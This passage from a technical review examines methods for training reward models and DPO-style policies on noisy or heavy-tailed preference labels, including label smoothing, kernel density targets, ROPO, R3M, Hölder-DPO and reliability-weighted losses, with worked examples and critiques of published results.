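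*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) focuses mainly on rare comparisons. In its example, the first of three outputs has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. The dataset compares the first output with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. That single label favours the third output with probability 0.27. When it does, minimising the logistic loss keeps raising the third output's score further above the first's, and a policy trained to maximise the learned reward ends up choosing the third output, whose true reward is 0.

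Their remedy changes the labels during training. After each pass through the data, every label moves part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − s) · old label + s · σ(margin),

where s is a step size between 0 and 1. On common comparisons the model learns the true frequencies before the labels have moved much. On rare ones it has learned almost nothing, so it still predicts about 0.5, and the label drifts there before it can do much damage.

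Zhu and colleagues tested this with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF prompts and replies, using labels that a larger reward model generated. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss with changing labels kept falling. A policy trained against the reward model with changing labels also kept improving, but one trained against the ordinary reward model got worse after a few thousand steps. The step size for updating the labels was 0.7, so the original label had a weight of only 9% after two passes.

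Such a large step carries risks that the theory doesn't cover. The proof that common pairs keep the right margins assumes that the labels hardly change over all of training. Zhu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified continuous version, that the only resting point is no preference at all. The actual update rule looks less fragile, because a label stops moving once it equals the prediction, whatever that prediction is. But this also lets the model reinforce its own mistakes. If it learns early that longer answers win, the labels that contradict this soon lose most of their weight. Zhu and colleagues found that returning to the best checkpoint after each pass helped, because bad intermediate labels could harm the model.

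### Why uniform smoothing suits heavy tails badly

Heavy-tailed noise differs from Bradley-Terry noise mainly in its errors on easy pairs. Uniform smoothing subtracts ε from the weight of every label. With ε = 0.2, the weight of a label on an undecided pair drops from 0.5 to 0.3, a 40% loss. The weight of a wrong label on a pair with a true margin of 4 drops from 0.98 to 0.78, a 20% loss. Wrong labels on easy pairs therefore keep a larger share of their weight than informative labels on close pairs.

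The resulting margins are wrong too. The table below takes the Cauchy noise of the previous section and assumes a flip rate of 5%.

| True gap | Ordinary loss | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 2.05 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 2.41 | no finite optimum |

Close pairs need almost no correction here, but the pair with a gap of 5 needs a large one. cDPO shrinks all the gaps, especially the large ones. rDPO inflates the smallest gap, leaves the gap of 5 too small and overestimates the gap for the easiest pair, where only 3.6% of the labels are wrong. Assuming a lower rate of wrong labels would fix that overestimate but leave the gap of 5 even further from its true value.

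Pair-specific soft labels don't automatically solve this. Ten reward models trained on plenty of Cauchy-noise labels would all learn the same compressed gaps, and a soft label based on their average would reproduce those gaps. On the pair with a gap of 5, labels contradict confident predictions 7% of the time, so CALS would smooth more, which reduces the margin to about 1.9.

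## Does kernel density smoothing protect against heavy tails?

Kernel density smoothing protects only partly against heavy tails. It limits the influence of an extreme score's size, but an output wrongly scored highest in its group still gets most of the training target. In small groups, an outlier can also make the other outputs look nearly equal. Published experiments show mixed results, and simpler methods based on ranks or medians seem at least as promising.

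### From noisy scores to a target

Kernel density smoothing applies only when training uses numerical scores for a group of outputs, because a binary label has no magnitude to smooth. The main test is Anchored DPO (ADPO), a preprint that Wang posted in October 2025 and had revised six times by January 2026. As described earlier, when the target is a softmax of raw scores, one enormous score can take nearly all of the probability. Wang instead puts the scores through a kernel density estimate (KDE) first.

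For a group of P outputs, the method has four steps:

1. Place a Gaussian bump on each noisy score and average the bumps. The result is a smooth estimate of how the group's scores are distributed. The width of each bump, called the bandwidth h, is P^(−1/5) times the standard deviation of the scores.
2. For each output i, find the share of this distribution that lies below its score s_i. This cumulative probability is F_i = average over all j of Φ((s_i − s_j) / h), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian.
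3. Take the logit, log(F_i / (1 − F_i)).
4. Divide the logits by a reward temperature and apply a softmax to get the target.

The bandwidth formula is Scott's rule, which a later version of the preprint uses. The first version used Silverman's rule, which is very similar.

Suppose four outputs have true scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, but noise turns the third score into 40. The reward temperature is 1.

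| Output | True score | Observed score | Cumulative probability | Logit | KDE target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.403 | −0.39 | 7.8% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.383 | −0.48 | 7.2% |
| C | 0 | 40 | 0.872 | 1.92 | 78.9% |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0.343 | −0.65 | 6.0% |

The KDE helps, since a softmax of the raw scores would give C almost all of the target. But C still gets about nine times the 8.7% it should, and output A gets less than a tenth of the target when it should get 64.4%.

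The policy then learns to match the target. ADPO doesn't compare the target directly with the policy's probabilities. For each output in the group, it takes the log of the ratio between the policy π and the reference policy π_ref, divides it by a second temperature τ and applies a softmax. Training brings this "anchored" distribution as close as possible to the target q. If the match is perfect, the policy's probabilities are proportional to

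π_ref · q^τ.

The policy therefore depends on both the target and the reference policy, which matters for judging the experiments.

### Why the outlier still wins

Kernel density smoothing centres a bump on each output's score, so half of that bump lies below the score. In a group of P outputs, this half adds 1/(2P) to the output's cumulative probability, which therefore can't fall below 1/(2P). The other half lies above the score, so the cumulative probability can't rise above 1 − 1/(2P). In a group of four, the limits are 0.125 and 0.875, and the logits stay between −1.95 and 1.95.

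Wang illustrates the method with an outlier whose cumulative probability is 0.001. A value that low requires a group of at least 500 outputs, but the lowest possible value in a group of eight is 0.0625. Wang also clips cumulative probabilities at one in a million as a safeguard, but this would have no effect in groups of fewer than 500,000 outputs.

The true limits are tighter than Wang's example suggests, and they make the size of an outlier almost irrelevant. If C's observed score were 4,000 or 4 million instead of 40, C's share of the target would be 79.0%. Larger groups lower this share only a little. An output whose score is far enough from all the others gets about 73% of the target in a group of eight and 70% in a group of sixteen. At a reward temperature of 1, its share never drops below two thirds, however large the group.

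C gets so much mainly because it ranks first. Even with a bandwidth of 1, close to the value for the true scores, C would have received 76% of the target. The outlier raises the bandwidth from 0.98 to 14.9 because it inflates the standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1 and −1 are then so close together compared with the bandwidth that their cumulative probabilities are nearly the same. A's share should be about 20 times D's but is only 1.3 times.

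With a negative outlier, this blurring can make the KDE worse than no smoothing. In the earlier example, the raw softmax gave A almost no probability but still gave B, C and D 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If A's score drops from 2 to −40 and the other scores are correct, the KDE gives B, C and D 35.2%, 32.3% and 29.7%, so the policy learns very little about which of the three is best.

The bandwidth also affects the target even in groups without outliers. It is proportional to the spread of the scores, so multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change the target. For true scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the KDE target is 66.8%, 22.1%, 8.3% and 2.8%, close to the raw softmax. For scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01, the KDE target is the same, whereas the raw softmax gives each output about 25%. In a group of near ties, a tiny amount of noise determines which output ranks first, and the KDE target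 then strongly favours that output.

### The results changed between versions

Wang tested ADPO on simulated data. In the setup described in full in a later version of the paper, each context and each candidate output is a list of eight random numbers, and a small fixed neural network computes the true reward. Wang trains the policies, which are also small networks, on 10,000 groups of four outputs with noisy scores and tests them on 1,000 new groups. The main measure, WinMass, is the average probability that a policy gives to the output with the highest true reward. Random guessing in groups of four would score 0.25.

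The 12 scenarios cover four kinds of difficulty, each at three levels. One kind adds Cauchy noise to the scores, with a scale of 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Another adds Gaussian noise and gives some scores a disturbance with ten times the usual standard deviation. At the heaviest level, 20% of scores receive this disturbance, so 59% of groups contain at least one such score and 18% contain two or more. The ordinary noise at that level also has a standard deviation more than twice that of the true rewards. The third kind flips labels at random, and the fourth changes the contexts between training and testing.

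In the first version, the KDE looked best under heavy contamination, with a WinMass of 0.68, compared with 0.61 for anchored training on pairs and 0.53 for anchored training on raw group scores. Under moderate noise it did worst, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.62 for pairs and 0.60 for raw group scores.

The advantage under heavy contamination is hard to trust, because the KDE scored only 0.59 on clean data and adding noise shouldn't make the best output easier to find. The result may partly reflect that WinMass measures confidence as well as correctness, so a policy that ranks outputs correctly can still score poorly if its target is flat. It may also be partly due to chance, since Wang averaged results over ten random seeds only for moderate noise.

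The KDE was also more sensitive to temperature. Wang tried values from 0.5 to 4 for both the reward temperature and the policy's softmax temperature. WinMass ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for the KDE, but only from 0.61 to 0.62 for training on pairs. The limit on the logits may explain some of the KDE's sensitivity. In a group of four with the example's true scores, the KDE target at a reward temperature of 4 gives the best output only 36% of the probability, even without noise. A raw softmax can stay much sharper at the same temperature if the noisy scores are widely spread. A later version reports a range of 0.58 to 0.63 for raw group scores, so the KDE's highest WinMass was still below the lowest for raw scores.

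Results for Cauchy noise, the most direct test of heavy tails, also changed. In the third version, the KDE did best at all three noise levels among the methods that train on whole groups. In the sixth, it did best at only one, and raw scores did better at the heaviest level, where the KDE should help most. In the seventh version, from January 2026, Wang instead derives ADPO from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

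Even the third version doesn't recommend the KDE in general. Its guide to choosing a method lists both raw scores and the KDE for heavy-tailed noise, but only raw scores when the type of noise is unknown.

### Most of the gain came from the reference policy

Wang reports large gains for ADPO over "standard DPO", up to 93% in one version. The 93% comes from comparing ADPO's WinMass of 0.725 with DPO's 0.375. Wang also describes this as DPO degrading by up to 93%, but 0.375 is 48% below 0.725.

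The baseline Wang calls standard DPO isn't DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it, because it has no reference term. Wang argues that DPO anchors the difference between two outputs to the reference policy, while ADPO anchors each output before comparing them. For a pair, these are algebraically identical, and with hard labels ADPO's loss is the ordinary DPO loss with β = 1/τ. So Wang's comparison between standard DPO and pairwise ADPO with hard labels is between DPO without its reference policy and DPO with it. The third version of the paper recommends this hard-label method for heavy Gaussian noise with outliers, with an expected gain of 62% to 79%. This is better evidence for keeping the reference policy in DPO than for any new way of handling noise.

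The reference policy was also unusually good. In the first version it was close to the model that generated the true rewards. In later versions Wang trained it on clean data for 30 steps of 32 groups each, so it saw up to 960 correctly scored groups. The baseline didn't get this information. A developer with a noisy dataset usually has no clean sample, and one who had it could also use it to check or filter the scores.

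Wang acknowledges the problem and reports a check in the third version. With a randomly initialised reference policy, ADPO still did 8% to 15% better than the baseline under the middle level of Gaussian noise with outliers. Wang concludes that the anchoring itself matters more than the quality of the reference. But the quality of the reference seems to matter more, because ADPO's lead in the same scenario was about 62% (0.716 against 0.440) with a pretrained reference, and most of that lead disappeared with the random one. Training the reference for 100 steps added only 2% to 3%, which makes sense if it had already learned most of what mattered in the first 30 steps.

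In another test, Wang removed the anchor from the method that trains on whole groups. With the anchor, WinMass was 51.2% higher under Gaussian noise with outliers and 24.0% higher under Cauchy noise. These effects are large compared with most differences between the KDE and raw scores.

A good reference can help because it enters the formula for the final policy. For example, suppose the reference gives the best output a probability of 40% and the other three 20% each. If the target is the raw softmax of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the policy with τ = 1 gives the best output about 78%, compared with 64% under a uniform reference. But Wang's written definition of WinMass uses the anchored distribution, which divides the reference back out. Under that definition, the reference should matter much less than it did, so it is unclear what the reported scores measure.

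Other figures also conflict. One version's abstract says that methods using whole groups did best in 11 of the 12 scenarios, but the discussion says 9. Its temperature test puts pairwise training at 0.61 to 0.62, while its comparison of model sizes gives 0.716 for the same method under moderate noise. The temperature results may be left over from an earlier version.

Wang warns that the findings need testing on language models and human feedback. The policies had 8,000 to 260,000 parameters, and the noise on each score was independent of the output. A network trained on thousands of groups can average out much of this noise, but not a reward model's consistent bias towards certain kinds of text.

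### Hard labels against soft labels

ADPO can also train on pairs with either hard labels or soft labels calculated from the noisy scores. In the third version, hard labels did better in 8 of the 12 scenarios. Soft labels did better when the contexts changed between training and testing. Wang attributes this to soft labels preserving information about confidence.

Wang suggests that hard labels work as an implicit outlier detector, because their gradients either fully update the model or ignore a corrupted pair. The preprint's gradient formula doesn't support this, because each pair's gradient is proportional to the difference between the model's predicted probability and the label. As in ordinary DPO, a wrong hard label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore gets nearly the largest possible weight.

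The relative weight of outliers is a more likely explanation. A model that has not yet learned anything predicts 0.5 for every pair. An ordinary pair with a score gap of 0.5 has a soft label of σ(0.5) = 0.62, which gives it a weight of 0.12 in training. A pair with a gap of 40, caused by an outlier, has a soft label of practically 1 and a weight of 0.5, about four times as much. Hard labels raise the ordinary pair's weight to 0.5, the same as the outlier's. In this sense, converting scores to hard labels protects against heavy-tailed scores without any density estimate.

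The WinMass measure may also favour hard labels. Soft labels keep a policy uncertain about close pairs, which is often correct, but WinMass goes up whenever the policy puts more probability on the best output, even if that confidence isn't justified. A calibration test could give a different result.

Soft labels based on several people's votes are less exposed to gross errors than Wang's, which depend on a single noisy score for each output. With ten annotators, one careless vote can change the label by at most 0.1. Wang notes that soft labels might do better with well-calibrated judgements from several annotators, but doesn't test this.

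### Ranks and medians

A developer who wants to ignore the size of an outlier can use ranks directly. The output ranked k-th from the bottom gets a cumulative probability of (k − ½)/P, and the remaining steps stay the same. Wang's method approaches this as the bandwidth approaches zero. In a group of four at a reward temperature of 1, the outputs always get 74.4%, 17.7%, 6.4% and 1.5% of the target in order of rank. An outlier can still take the top place, but it can't make the other outputs harder to tell apart.

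Another option is to subtract the group's median from every score, divide by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from that median), and cap the results, at plus and minus 2 for example, before applying the softmax. One outlier in a group of four hardly affects either median. On clean scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, this method gives exactly the same target as the raw softmax. But like the KDE, it rescales every group, so it exaggerates the differences between nearly tied scores unless the developer sets a minimum for the deviation. It also breaks down when half the scores in a group are extreme.

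To compare the methods, suppose noise replaces one of the four scores, chosen at random, with +40 or −40. The table gives the average target over all eight cases. A flexible policy would learn this average from many such groups, because it minimizes the loss.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw softmax, no outlier | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Raw softmax | 40% | 27% | 18% | 15% |
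| KDE | 27% | 26% | 24% | 23% |
| Ranks | 44% | 27% | 16% | 12% |
| Median, capped at 2 | 40% | 28% | 18% | 14% |

The KDE clearly does worst here, because the wider bandwidth removes most of the information in the three correct scores. Raw scores do surprisingly well on average, since positive outliers affect all four outputs equally often and so favour none in the long run. This may be one reason raw scores beat the KDE at the heaviest Cauchy level in the sixth version. But the example is extreme. If D's score in the original group becomes 10 and the others stay correct, the KDE gives A, B and C 9.9%, 7.0% and 4.8%, which preserves more of their order.

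All three alternatives to the raw softmax also have an advantage that averages don't show. A positive outlier gets all the weight in the raw softmax target, but only about three quarters of the weight in a target based on ranks or medians. With few groups, outliers have less chance to cancel, so limiting their weight makes training less erratic. A better comparison would be to train policies with each target on the same small and large datasets.

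None of these methods corrects a wrong rank, because the group alone doesn't show whether a score of 40 is an error or an excellent output. Dropping any score too far from the median would give A, B and D 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5% in the first example, which is close to ideal. But the same rule would also discard a correct score for an exceptional output, and finding such rare outputs is often the reason for generating a group.

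Scoring each output several times and taking the median can correct its rank. With standard Cauchy noise, the median of three independent scores cuts the chance of an error above +10 from about 3% to about 0.3%, and the median of five cuts it to about 0.03%. Taking the mean doesn't help, because the mean of several independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error. Using the median requires two or four extra judgements per output, and the errors must be independent. Running the same reward model again gives the same error, so the extra scores have to come from other people or from models with different faults.

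Other researchers also train on rankings. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, report that their ranking objective is robust to noise. Zhao, Wang and Yin, in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, replace the Bradley-Terry model with an objective based on normalised discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of ranking quality that gives more credit for getting the top places right. Neither paper tests Wang's KDE. An objective that gives most credit to the top places may be more vulnerable to a positive outlier, because the outlier takes the top place.

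## Can the loss discount labels it has reason to doubt?

A loss can give less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts. On randomly flipped data, methods that do this usually produce better policies than ordinary DPO. But many of the labels they discount are correct, and it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from handling the flipped labels. The approach looks most promising against errors on easy pairs, the kind that heavy-tailed noise adds, although the evidence for that comes mainly from simulations.

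### How the weight changes with the margin

A small group of scores isn't enough to tell whether an extreme score is an error, but a model trained on thousands of other labels provides more evidence. If the model has learned to prefer working code to broken code, a label that favours the broken code is suspect. DPO nevertheless gives such a label nearly the largest possible weight.

R3M, the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, in effect caps the weight at a chosen limit. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lets the weight fall part of the way back when the disagreement is strong. Hölder-DPO, the loss in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025), lets it fall to zero. The table shows each weight as a multiple of the weight on a pair the model is undecided about. The letters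 in brackets are the methods' settings.

| Margin | DPO | R3M (λ = 0.5) | ROPO (α = 14) | Hölder-DPO (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| −4 | 1.96 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| −8 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

Statisticians call a loss "redescending" if the weight it gives a label returns to zero when the label and the model disagree extremely. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, cDPO and rDPO limit the influence of a flipped label but are not redescending, and they claim that no earlier alignment method was.

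The negative log-likelihood for a known flip rate ε, −log[(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m)], is a much older loss that does have this property. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered and rejected it. With ε = 0.2, its weight on the table's scale is 0.77 at a margin of −2, 0.17 at −4 and 0.003 at −8. When the model is very confident that a label is wrong, the possibility of a flip accounts for nearly all of the label's likelihood, so the label has almost no further effect on training.

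### Exceptions look like errors

Discounting does harm when the model contradicts a correct label. Suppose the detailed answer is better in 95% of a dataset's pairs. The other 5% come from people who asked for a single line and rightly preferred the short answer. Partway through training, the model scores the detailed answer 3 points higher in every pair, so its scores contradict the correct labels on that 5%.

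Under the logistic loss, each of those labels has a weight of 0.95 and each of the others 0.047, so the 5% supply 51% of the total weight. This is how DPO learns exceptions after it has learned the rule. With the settings in the table, their share falls to 36% under R3M, 11% under ROPO and 5% under Hölder-DPO. A method that reverses suspect labels would push the model further towards detailed answers.

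The margin alone can't distinguish these labels from flips. If the loss discounts them, the model may never learn the exception, so it keeps contradicting the labels and the loss keeps discounting them. This self-confirmation problem affects all the methods below, though not equally. All labels have the same weight at the first step, so the problem arises only later, once the model has learned the common pattern but not the exceptions, or has picked up a wrong pattern from early noise.

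### A gentler loss and a filter

ROPO changes the loss and also removes data. Up to a constant factor, its loss is

−log σ(m) + α · σ(−m),

and the weight of a label is proportional to σ(−m) · (1 + α · σ(m)). At α = 14, the value Liang and colleagues mainly use, the weight on an extremely contradicted label levels off at a quarter of its peak.

The ROPO paper proves that random flips, at any rate below one half, don't change which model minimises the added term σ(−m). But that model gives 100% probability to whichever output people prefer more often, even if the true preference is only 60%. Including the ordinary DPO term makes the result less extreme. With both terms, α = 14 and plenty of labels, a 60% preference becomes 88%. In the earlier example, where flips reduce a 90% preference to 74%, the model settles at 97%, a margin of 3.3 where the true margin is 2.2. ROPO therefore overcorrects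 for the shrinkage from flips. Some of its advantage over DPO may come from larger margins, which act like a smaller β.

In each round of filtering, ROPO trains the model, drops the pairs with the highest losses (20% of the data by default) and trains again on the rest. Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss is a poor guide to which pairs to drop. They show that with 30% of labels flipped and preferences of 60%, the DPO loss reliably separates clean labels from flipped ones only when the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their optimum. The added term can separate them when the probabilities are within 50 points.

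This comparison overstates the difference between the two losses. The optimum is 54% for DPO and 100% for the added term, so both conditions only require the model to favour the better output. Both losses rise steadily as the margin falls, so on the same model the filter would select the same pairs with either one. The advantage must come from training, because a model trained with ROPO's loss has fitted fewer wrong labels by the time the filter runs.

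Liang and colleagues measured how often high-loss pairs had flipped labels, using Reddit summaries and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters). Of the 20% of pairs with the highest losses, about 34% had flipped labels under DPO and 60% under ROPO, so even under ROPO two in five were unflipped. If pairs were chosen at random, the share with flipped labels would equal the flip rate, which was 20% or 40% in their experiments.

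ROPO recovers some of the lost prompts by having the model write new answers to them and pairing each new answer with the original ones. It assumes the originals are better and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. This recovers the prompt but not a discarded exception, because the pair with the lowest loss is the one the model already ranks most confidently in the assumed order.

GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. With Llama 2, DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% without added flips to 35.2% at a 40% flip rate, while ROPO's stayed at about 79%. ROPO led by 22 points even without added flips, which Liang and colleagues attribute to noise in the original labels.

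An ablation with Mistral (7 billion parameters) on UltraFeedback measured how much each part of the method helped. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO won 82.7% of comparisons. The new loss raised this to 86.3%, adding the filter raised it to 88.1%, and adding the recovered prompts lowered it slightly to 87.7%. Liang and colleagues call the filter the most effective part, but here the loss contributed about twice as much. Without added flips, the new loss alone did worse than DPO, at 89.2% against 90.6%, so the discount reduced performance on cleaner data.

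### An outlier term for each pair

R3M gives every pair its own number δ, which can explain away a label that the rewards can't. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(m + δ) + λ · |δ|.

The penalty λ · |δ|, called an ℓ1 penalty, keeps δ at exactly zero for most pairs. For a given margin, the best value is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).

Substituting this back gives the label a weight of σ(−m) or λ, whichever is smaller. R3M is therefore equivalent to a logistic loss that becomes a straight line where σ(−m) exceeds λ, even though it appears to estimate thousands of extra numbers.

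Capping a label's weight protects less than letting the weight fall, but it keeps the loss convex. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, training then can't get stuck in a poor solution because of where it started. Losses whose weight falls lack this guarantee. But the cap exaggerates ordinary preferences, because it also limits Bradley-Terry labels that favour the worse output. With λ = 0.5 and no other wrong labels, a true gap of 1 becomes a margin of about 1.5.

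The paper proves that the squared error of the estimated rewards is at most a constant times

(number of outliers + number of prompt-output combinations) / number of labels.

The error approaches zero as the dataset grows if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of labels. If a fixed 10% of labels are bad, the bound on the error does not shrink to zero. The proof assumes a finite set of prompts and outputs, bounded rewards and a limit on the size of each outlier. The bound's constant grows exponentially with that limit, so the guarantee is weakest when outliers can be large.

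The theorem also gives no reason to prefer R3M to ordinary training. It sets the penalty so high that λ equals 1 in the formula above. The slope of the logistic loss is always below 1, so moving δ away from zero adds more penalty than it removes loss, and every outlier term is zero. The estimator in the theorem is therefore the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, so the same bound holds for ordinary training.

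The experiments used a lower λ. With Llama 2 as the policy and Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, R3M combined with DPO beat the starting model on 64.1% of 800 HH-RLHF prompts, compared with 59.9% for DPO alone. On summaries, the win rates were 62.1% and 57.7%. A baseline that trained DPO once, kept only the pairs with large margins and trained again did about as well on summaries (62.6%) but worse on HH-RLHF (55.1%), and it took twice the compute.

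R3M gave a positive outlier term to only 1.2% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. The first figure is far below the usual estimates that 20% to 40% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong. It depends on λ, so it isn't a measurement of noise. It is also hard to see how discounting so few labels could account for a gain of four points.

### When influence falls to zero

DPO minimises the KL divergence between the recorded labels and the model's predictions. Hölder-DPO replaces KL with a family of divergences that depend on a number γ, where γ = 0 gives back ordinary DPO. In one version, with p for the distribution of the labels and q for the model's, training minimises

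γ · (average of q^γ under q) − (1 + γ) · (average of q^γ under p).

Fujisawa and colleagues show that a flipped label's influence is then the DPO gradient times σ(m)^γ. The label's weight becomes σ(m)^γ · σ(−m), which goes to zero as the margin m becomes very negative. With γ = 1, this weight has the same shape as the weight from ROPO's added term alone.

The formal result shows that the influence of a vanishingly small share of flipped labels disappears as the reward gap on the flipped pair grows without limit. It requires the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities to be bounded and to change smoothly. This is weaker than the claim that severe noise leaves the model unchanged.

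To handle larger shares of flips, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the probability the correct model gives a flipped label, raised to the power γ, is close to zero. This is reasonable for a pair with a true gap of 5, where a flipped label has a probability of 0.007, but less so for a pair with a gap of 1, where the probability is 0.27. The assumption therefore suits gross errors on easy pairs much better than random flips, many of which fall on close pairs.

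If the assumption holds, the method can also estimate the share of flipped labels without clean data and rank labels from most to least trustworthy by the probability the model assigns them. This requires no gradients, so it takes little compute on large datasets. Fujisawa and colleagues report that the method detected substantial noise in the HH-RLHF data and that removing the suspect labels improved several training methods. But a valid label for a rare preference also gets a low probability, so the ranking can't distinguish it from a mistake.

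### Reversing suspect labels

Three methods from 2026 go further and let some labels count for the opposite output.

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small share of pairs dominates each batch update late in DPO training. Its method limits both the direction and the size of these updates. To limit the direction, it computes the loss on each label minus the loss on its reverse, which simplifies to −m. It then mixes the reversed loss into the few pairs with the most negative margins, up to an average of 30% per batch. To limit the size, it pulls losses above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way down towards that level.

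Pythia-2.8B was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with randomly flipped labels. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates, and a safety classifier measured how often the models gave unsafe answers. Dr. DPO, the strongest of the other methods, uses worst-case reweighting.

| Flip rate | DPO, win rate | Dr. DPO, win rate | CompassDPO, win rate | DPO, unsafe | CompassDPO, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2% | 57.4% | 59.9% | 57.1% | 13.0% |
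| 10% | 45.1% | 56.6% | 58.2% | 60.8% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 66.3% | 18.9% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 52.9% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO did best at every flip rate, but the results don't show that it withstands flipped labels better. Its win rate fell by 4.8 points as the flip rate rose from 0% to 30%, while DPO's fell by only 2.4. CompassDPO already had most of its lead when no labels were flipped. DPO had also learned little, since Pythia already won 40.2% without any preference training. In an ablation, limiting the size of updates helped more than changing their direction.

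Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each label as clean, flipped or uninformative. They first standardise the margin by subtracting a running average m̄ and dividing by a running standard deviation:

z = (m − m̄) / standard deviation.

A high z counts as evidence that the label is clean, a low z as evidence that it is flipped, and a z near zero as evidence that the pair is a tie. A softmax turns this evidence into three weights, which mix the ordinary loss, the reversed loss and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the trained policies won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a smaller set of comparisons, the method led ROPO by 56.75% to 56.5% on one benchmark and by 61.25% to 55% on another.

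Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, well into training it can treat a label as suspect even when the model favours the labelled winner. Suppose the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. A pair with a margin of 1 then has z = −1, which counts as evidence of a flip, although the model gives the labelled winner a 73% chance of being better.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* avoids this by dividing by the spread without subtracting the average. Its method, RW-DPO, gives each label a reliability w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

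w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m).

This is the flip-rate likelihood with a separate flip probability for each pair. At w = 1 the pair trains as in DPO, at w = ½ it has no effect, and at w = 0 it counts fully for the other output. Without a further constraint, training could treat any label the model fits poorly as flipped, so RW-DPO adds a penalty for lowering w. The penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so it remains finite even when a label is fully reversed.

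In the language-model experiments, a label kept full reliability unless its margin was more than 0.85 units of spread below zero. On the first pass, a label 2 units below zero would get a reliability of w = 0.66, and one 4 units below would get 0.58. The reliability of doubted labels stayed above ½ throughout, so RW-DPO discounted these labels without reversing any.

### Do the corrections land on the flipped labels?

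*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compares these methods on the same data with flipped labels. Each method was used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. A Skywork reward model then compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. cDPO and rDPO were given the true flip rate. The last two rows show the share of each method's total correction that fell on pairs with flipped labels.

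| | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, win rate | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, win rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, win rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, win rate | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO, win rate | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| PLC-DPO, correction on flipped pairs | – | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| RW-DPO, correction on flipped pairs | – | 26% | 43% | 51% |

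The share of PLC-DPO's corrections that fell on flipped labels was no higher than the flip rate, which is what choosing pairs at random would give. RW-DPO's corrections were about twice as accurate as chance. It treated 30% to 31% of the flipped labels as doubtful, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. At a flip rate of 10%, only about a quarter of the labels it treated as doubtful were flipped, and even at 30% only half were.

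Yet the two methods had the same average win rate. If PLC-DPO can match RW-DPO without locating the flips, something else must account for much of its success. Both methods also beat DPO with no added flips, and neither got worse as flips increased. UltraFeedback's own labelling errors could explain part of this, or both methods may improve training in some other way. Randomly shuffling RW-DPO's weights among the pairs and retraining would help test this. If the win rate stayed at 54%, precision would not explain it.

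The same paper also measures the error directly in simulations, where the true preferences are known. The simulations use a linear reward model with randomly flipped labels, and each method's settings were chosen on clean data. RW-DPO cut the overall error from DPO's 0.632 to 0.381, but the flip-rate likelihood, which uses a single flip rate for all pairs, did almost as well at 0.385, and rDPO reached 0.406. Nearly all of the gain came from restoring the size of the rewards. The error in their direction, which determines how the model ranks outputs, fell only from 0.383 to 0.378, compared with 0.150 for a model trained on the true labels.

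RW-DPO has one clear advantage over the single flip rate, which is its lower error when no labels are flipped. In that case, its overall error was 0.178, close to DPO's 0.162, while the flip-rate likelihood had an error of 0.311.

### What a warm start can fix

Methods usually address the self-confirmation problem by delaying their corrections. CompassDPO makes no reversals during the first 30% of training. PLC-DPO starts with ordinary DPO, phases in its corrections and keeps them small for pairs where no state clearly dominates. RW-DPO completes an ordinary DPO fit before treating any label as suspect.

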